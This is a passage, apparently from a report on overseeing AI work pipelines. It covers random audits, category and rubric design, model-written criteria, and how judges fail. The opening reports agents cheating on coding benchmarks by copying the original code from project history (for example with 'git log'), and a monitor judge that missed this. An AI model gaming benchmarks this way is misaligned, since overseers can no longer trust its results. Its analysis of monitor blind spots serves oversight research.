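This led them to a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project. The project's history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of cheating.

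| Benchmark | Order suggested by Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

The method loses much of its advantage if every agent cheats in the same way, because the groups then look alike. Cheating that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster, and an unusual cluster may reflect a different but legitimate way of working.

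### Audits that ignore the categories

Every search so far depends on some way of grouping or comparing the work. A random audit doesn't. The operator draws a sample from everything the pipeline handled, whatever its category or verdict, and has people judge it afresh. If a subgroup makes up a share p of the work, the chance that n random cases include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to be no more than 0.05:

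n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By this rule, an audit needs about 150 cases for a subgroup that makes up 2% of the work, and the 3,000 mentioned earlier for one that makes up 0.1%.

An auditor can draw a member of the group without drawing a mistake. In the file-edit example, oversight missed 8 bad settings edits in 10,000 edits (0.08%), so an auditor needs about 3,750 random edits for a 95% chance of drawing one. An auditor who already suspected settings edits could sample only from those, where 4% are misses, and would need about 75. The searches above are therefore useful even when their evidence is weak, because they can give an auditor a group to sample from. The random audit is still worth keeping for groups that nobody suspects.

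If an audit finds no misses in n random cases, the same rule puts the true share of misses below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) applies it to a mental health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations, chosen regardless of what the model judge or the safety classifier had decided, which gives an upper limit of 0.5%. That limit is a share of all conversations, so if only 1% of users were at risk, a rate just under it would mean that the system missed nearly half of them.

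The sample also has to come from all the work, including work the pipeline never recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A flag meant for internal use had switched off the logging as well as the blocking, so a random sample of any size from the classifiers' logs would have contained none of these exchanges.

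### Finding a case without seeing the fault

Searches based on error rates find a group only if the clustering separates it and the judge can recognise its errors. They could miss the office's health survey for both reasons. Clustering by topic would put it with dozens of harmless staff surveys, and a judge looking for names and identity numbers would pass it, so the cluster's error rate would stay low. A random audit doesn't depend on clustering, but an auditor with the same checklist could draw the survey and still pass it. If auditors recognise only half the faults they see, they need twice as many cases, or about 7,500 file edits instead of 3,750.

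Zhong and colleagues give a real example in which some agents on SWE-bench used the command "git log" to find the correct fix in a project's history. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the command as "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit.

Zhong and colleagues also added six examples of cheating, found with Hodoscope, to the instructions of four model judges on ImpossibleBench. This helped the two weakest judges. The strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, had caught 86% of the cheating at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it caught only 58% with the examples. They suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those tricks.

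## Finer categories, criteria for each task, and their costs

An operator who finds a group of tasks within a category where oversight is weak can give that group its own category. For example, the operator could move settings edits out of "routine file edits" and compare each change with a record of what the live system requires. But every split also divides the past cases, leaving fewer for writing and testing each set of criteria.

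### How narrow should a category be?

Mohlin (2014), in *Optimal categorization*, treats this as a problem of prediction. Someone sees part of an object's description and has to predict the rest. They use what they can see to put the object in a category, then predict that it will match the average of the past cases there. A narrow category contains more similar cases, but an average of only a few cases is unreliable. In a simple version of the calculation, a category with n past cases gives:

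expected squared error = (N + V) × (1 + 1/n)

N is noise, the variation among cases that look identical. V is the extra variation from grouping different kinds of cases together. The term 1/n reflects the error in estimating an average from n cases.

Suppose the office uses past faulty edits to predict how many hours a new one will take to repair. N is 4, and V is 1 if all edits share one category. If the typical repair time rises steadily across the range of edits, splitting the range into k equal categories divides V by k².

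| Number of categories | V in each | Error with 20 past cases in total | Error with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.25 | 5.03 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.68 | 4.29 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6.02 | 4.21 |

With 20 past cases, ten categories are worse than one. With 200, ten are slightly better than two.

Mohlin finds that the best category is wider when there is more noise, and narrower when the average changes quickly from one kind of case to the next, when there are more past cases, and when cases of that kind are common. Rare tasks therefore belong in broad categories if the aim is to be accurate on average. But average accuracy doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does. If a mistake on a rare task can take a service offline, an operator may reasonably accept lower average accuracy in exchange for a category that fits that task.

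Later economic models keep this balance. Jehiel and Mohlin (2025), in *Categorization in Games*, require each category to have enough observations and enough similarity among its members. *Categorization and Coordination* finds that coarse categories can be best for prediction when a person has few past experiences.

The comparison with oversight is loose because criteria aren't averages. Someone who understands deployment settings can write a good question about them without having seen a bad edit, but testing the question still requires examples. If an operator has 600 labelled bad outputs in one category and the true miss rate is 10%, the estimated rate will usually be within about 2.4 percentage points of it. If the same outputs are spread evenly over 30 categories, each category's estimate may be off by about 13 points.

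### A rubric for the family, checks for the task

*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* keeps the categories broad and adds a little for each task. Its system, AdaptRubric, judges whether an agent that operates apps through the screen has done what the user asked. It has four steps:

1. A router, which is a language model, reads the instruction and picks one of eight task families. Six cover finding information, creating or editing, deleting, communicating, moving content, and changing settings or views. Another is for tasks with several separate goals, and the last is a general fallback.
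2. The system looks up the family's rubric, which lists things to verify, common pitfalls and special rules.
3. A second model reads the instruction and the rubric, and may add one or two checks. Each check has to rest on something the instruction states, such as a value or a recipient.
4. A judge receives the instruction, the combined criteria, a record of the agent's actions and up to ten screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

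The family rubrics came from only 232 recorded attempts at phone tasks, an average of 29 per family. A model summarised what separated the successes from the failures, and revised a rubric when the rubric's verdict disagreed with the known result. No individual task has 29 past attempts to learn from, so the checks added for each task come from its instruction.

In one test case, the user asked the agent to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note, but the agent typed it below an existing sentence about watering the plants. Two rival graders passed the work. AdaptRubric's judge also passed it when given only the family rubric, which covered the edit in general but not its position. Given only the added check on position, the judge misread the order of the lines and passed the work again. Given both, it correctly failed the agent. In the terms used earlier, the task was atypical for the family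 rubric, and the misreading of the lines was judge error.

The same pattern appeared on a benchmark of 1,409 recorded attempts, about half of them successful. F1 here measures how well the judge recognised the successes.

| Criteria given to the judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Family rubric and added checks | 86.6 |
| Family rubric only | 84.6 |
| Added checks only | 84.6 |
| Neither | 80.7 |

Either part alone raised F1 by 3.9 points, and both together raised it by 5.9, so the two parts evidently correct many of the same mistakes. Using both parts instead of one changed accuracy by about two points, or 24 to 28 attempts. This comparison used a single judge model.

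*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* does not report how often the router picked the right family, and readers can't work this out from the table. Removing the family rubric shows the effect of having no rubric, but the wrong rubric could be worse than none. A routing error can also affect the added checks, because the model that writes them receives the chosen family and its rubric.

F1 doesn't show the miss rate either. On a separate set of phone tasks, AdaptRubric passed 11.2% of the failed attempts and its rival OS-Themis passed 10.8%, although OS-Themis was much less accurate overall because it rejected many more successes. On these figures, an overseer who cares mainly about bad work getting through would have little reason to prefer AdaptRubric, except that it uses far fewer tokens than OS-Themis. In an efficiency test, AdaptRubric used about 19,000 tokens per attempt, compared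 with 173,000 for OS-Themis and 17,000 for a simple grader that called a model once.

Requiring every added check to rest on the instruction keeps the judge from inventing requirements, but it also limits what the checks can find. A manager who asks for a summary of the health survey is unlikely to mention that one department has a single employee, so a model following this rule would have no basis for adding a check on small groups. These checks are good at finding work that ignores the instruction, but many of the failures that oversight has to catch involve things the user didn't think to mention.

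### When a general rubric is enough

Writing a complete rubric for every task takes more work. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) had a model turn web documents into about 102,000 questions, each with a reference answer and its own weighted rubric of about 11 criteria. They used these rubrics as rewards to train a small language model. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same questions with one general rubric, which covered qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

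| Benchmark | General rubric | Question-specific rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 45.66 | 54.88 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 45.97 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench (writing) | 39.19 | 38.24 |
| Average of four others (knowledge, maths and code) | 57.93 | 58.56 |
| Average of all seven | 51.79 | 52.69 |

The overall advantage of 0.9 points depends on IFEval. Without it, the general rubric would lead 52.81 to 52.32. This fits the trade-off described above, since one IFEval question may set a word limit and the next may forbid commas, and a general question about clarity checks neither. In writing tasks, the same few qualities may matter nearly every time.

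In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on HealthBench, where a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. The two studies used different models, training questions and general rubrics, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Both measured how well a model performed after training, not how many bad answers the rubrics let through. A rubric can be a useful reward on average and still lack the criterion needed to judge an unusual answer.

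### The category as a hint

Even with finer criteria, a misfiled task can be judged by the wrong ones if its category determines them. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give the category a smaller role. A small model assigns each request a rough label, such as a type of writing, or a general label when its confidence is low. The label guides another model as it writes a rubric for that request, but isn't used to calculate the score. A separate process finds requirements in the request that a program can test exactly, such as a word limit, and writes code to test them.

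Each answer then gets up to three scores between 0 and 1:

- For the rubric score, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and the system takes a weighted average.
- For the overall score, the judge rates the whole answer without the rubric.
- The code score is the share of exact tests that the answer passes.

In the main comparison, the final score was the unweighted average of the available scores. On RewardBench 2, the rubric score alone reached 77.0 and the overall score alone reached 80.0. Averaging the two gave 84.7, and adding the code tests raised this to 85.1. The tests helped most on precise instructions, raising the result from 68.3 to 71.0.

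The rubric alone did worse than no rubric, even though a strong model had written it for that specific request. A judge working through a list of narrow questions can miss faults that are obvious to anyone who reads the whole answer. The overall score gives the judge back some freedom to look beyond the list, and it doesn't depend on the label, so it still works if the router is wrong. Part of the gain may also come from averaging two imperfect judgements.

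Averaging scores is less suitable for oversight than for ranking answers. Suppose an answer meets every criterion in its rubric and scores 1, but the judge finds it troubling as a whole and gives it 0.4. The average is 0.7, which might be a pass. An overseer would do better to treat the gap as a warning and have someone review the answer. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly handle severe disagreement between the scores.

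Their method also takes less work per answer in training than it would in a deployed pipeline, because a model in training produces many answers to the same request and one rubric serves for all of them. An office agent may receive a given task only once, which makes the effort of writing a rubric harder to justify under Kaplow's argument about rules.

### Criteria that share the judge's blind spots

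Few organisations could pay people to write a rubric for every task, so in practice models would write the rubrics. If the model that writes a rubric lacks information about a problem, the rubric can't cover it, and a similar model applying the rubric probably won't detect it either. For example, a rubric written without information about China's ban on tutoring companies would omit the ban, and a model applying it would approve the earlier pitch in more detail than before.

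There is good evidence that rubrics written by models omit things experts want. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions that already had rubrics by medical experts. They then had GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers to meet every criterion in a model's rubric, and checked how many more of the experts' criteria the edited answers met.

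With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the edited answers gained 11% of the expert criteria that the originals had missed. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Answers edited instead to fail a model's rubric lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met.

Failing a model-written check is therefore a fairly good sign that something is wrong, but passing every check is much weaker evidence that an expert would be satisfied. The result varied with the model that wrote the answers, and two of the models tested did not show this pattern. The study shows only that the rubrics leave gaps that a judge would have to fill, not that judges overlook the same things as the models that write rubrics.

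Giving the rubric writer more information helps. In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical conversations and tested them on HealthBench. Training with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone gave a score of 32.0%. When the rubric writer also saw a reference answer, the score rose to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. The information behind the criteria may matter more than who writes them. In the office example, a list of department sizes might improve the criteria for the health survey more than a better model would.

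Rewriting unclear criteria can also make judges look more reliable without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies. They split existing rubrics into narrow questions and found those the judges disagreed on most. An editor model rewrote these questions using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other questions the same way.

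On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The control edits had almost no effect, so disagreement was a useful guide to which questions were unclear. But the judges' agreement with human experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and on a set of chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria set in advance.

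The likely reason is that the editor could not know which reading of an unclear question people intended. Suppose the office's criteria require that a document contain "no identifying information", and judges disagree about whether an average for a one-person department counts. If the editor changes the wording to "no names or identity numbers", the judges will stop disagreeing and all approve the health survey. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find such questions, and using the original instructions or a small set of human labels to decide what they should mean.

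More criteria also create more chances for ordinary mistakes. Before the main experiment, Han and Kim tried out a criterion that prohibited answers from asking the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer made up entirely of questions failed this criterion, then recorded the criterion as met.

### Three repairs that keep the categories

An operator can also leave the categories and criteria as they are and change how the pipeline uses them.

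| Repair | Can help with | Doesn't help with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter review of uncertain tasks | Misrouted tasks that the router doubts | Confident routing mistakes | Reviewers' time |
| Several categories' criteria at once | Misrouted tasks and tasks that mix kinds of work | Faults that no category asks about | More judging and more false alarms |
| Training for the worst group | Groups that the judge has rarely seen | Faults that the available information doesn't reveal | Some overall accuracy |

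We can compare the first two using the earlier office figures. Sending 300 doubtful tasks to a careful judge reduced expected misses from 4.2 to 3.4, or about 375 readings for each miss prevented. Applying the sensitive criteria to all 10,000 tasks would reduce expected misses to 2.5 but take 9,520 extra readings, or about 5,600 for each miss prevented. Stricter review of doubtful tasks needs far fewer readings per miss prevented in this example because those tasks included half of the misrouted ones.

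An operator could send a task to a person for stricter review when evidence is missing, as well as when the router's classification is uncertain. The output of AdaptRubric's judge also shows whether there was enough evidence and, if not, what was missing, such as proof that copied text had reached its destination. If the task is atypical, the person must also be free to look beyond the listed criteria.

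Applying several sets of criteria at once doesn't depend on any sign of doubt about a task's category, and it would have caught the cleaning company's bank account. But every added set can reject good work. If eight sets each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, and their mistakes are independent, about 34% of good outputs will fail at least one. Criteria for a different kind of work can reject much more, as when the software-patch verifier in Raj and colleagues' experiment failed every customer-service task.

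Judges therefore need the option of marking a criterion as not applicable. They could save effort by taking only the most important question from each category and asking it about every task. For example, they can easily answer "Does this change payment details, and has accounts confirmed the change?" for a seating plan.

AdaptRubric uses overlapping criteria only for tasks with several independent goals. The judge splits the task into parts and checks each part using the logic of its own task family. If any part fails, the whole task fails. This would suit a request to get a new branch office ready, provided the instruction names the separate jobs. The router uses only the instruction, so it can't account for a payment change that the agent later makes on its own initiative.

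Training for the worst group changes the judge instead of the criteria. When nobody has labelled the groups, Sohoni and colleagues estimate them in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Cluster the examples in each class by the features that the classifier computes.
3. Train a new classifier to do as well as possible on the worst cluster.

On the photographs of land and water birds, this raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. An operator would probably accept the lower overall accuracy if the worst subgroup were the deployment settings.

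The result depends heavily on the clusters. For the photographs of blond and non-blond people, every run produced a cluster that contained at least 88% of the blond men, but blond men could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. When the researchers clustered the photographs by features from a large, separately trained image model, the clusters matched the subgroup much better. Accuracy on the worst subgroup then reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% achieved with true subgroup labels. On the other datasets, the original features worked better, so an operator may have to try both and would need some labelled cases to tell which worked better.

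These experiments used image classifiers, and to apply the same method to a judge, the operator would need to be able to retrain it. An operator who can only use a judge through a company's service could still correct the judge's risk estimates for named groups, as multicalibration does.

Retraining also can't supply missing information. On the skin-cancer images, the method barely changed performance on the hardest benign lesions, and overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927.
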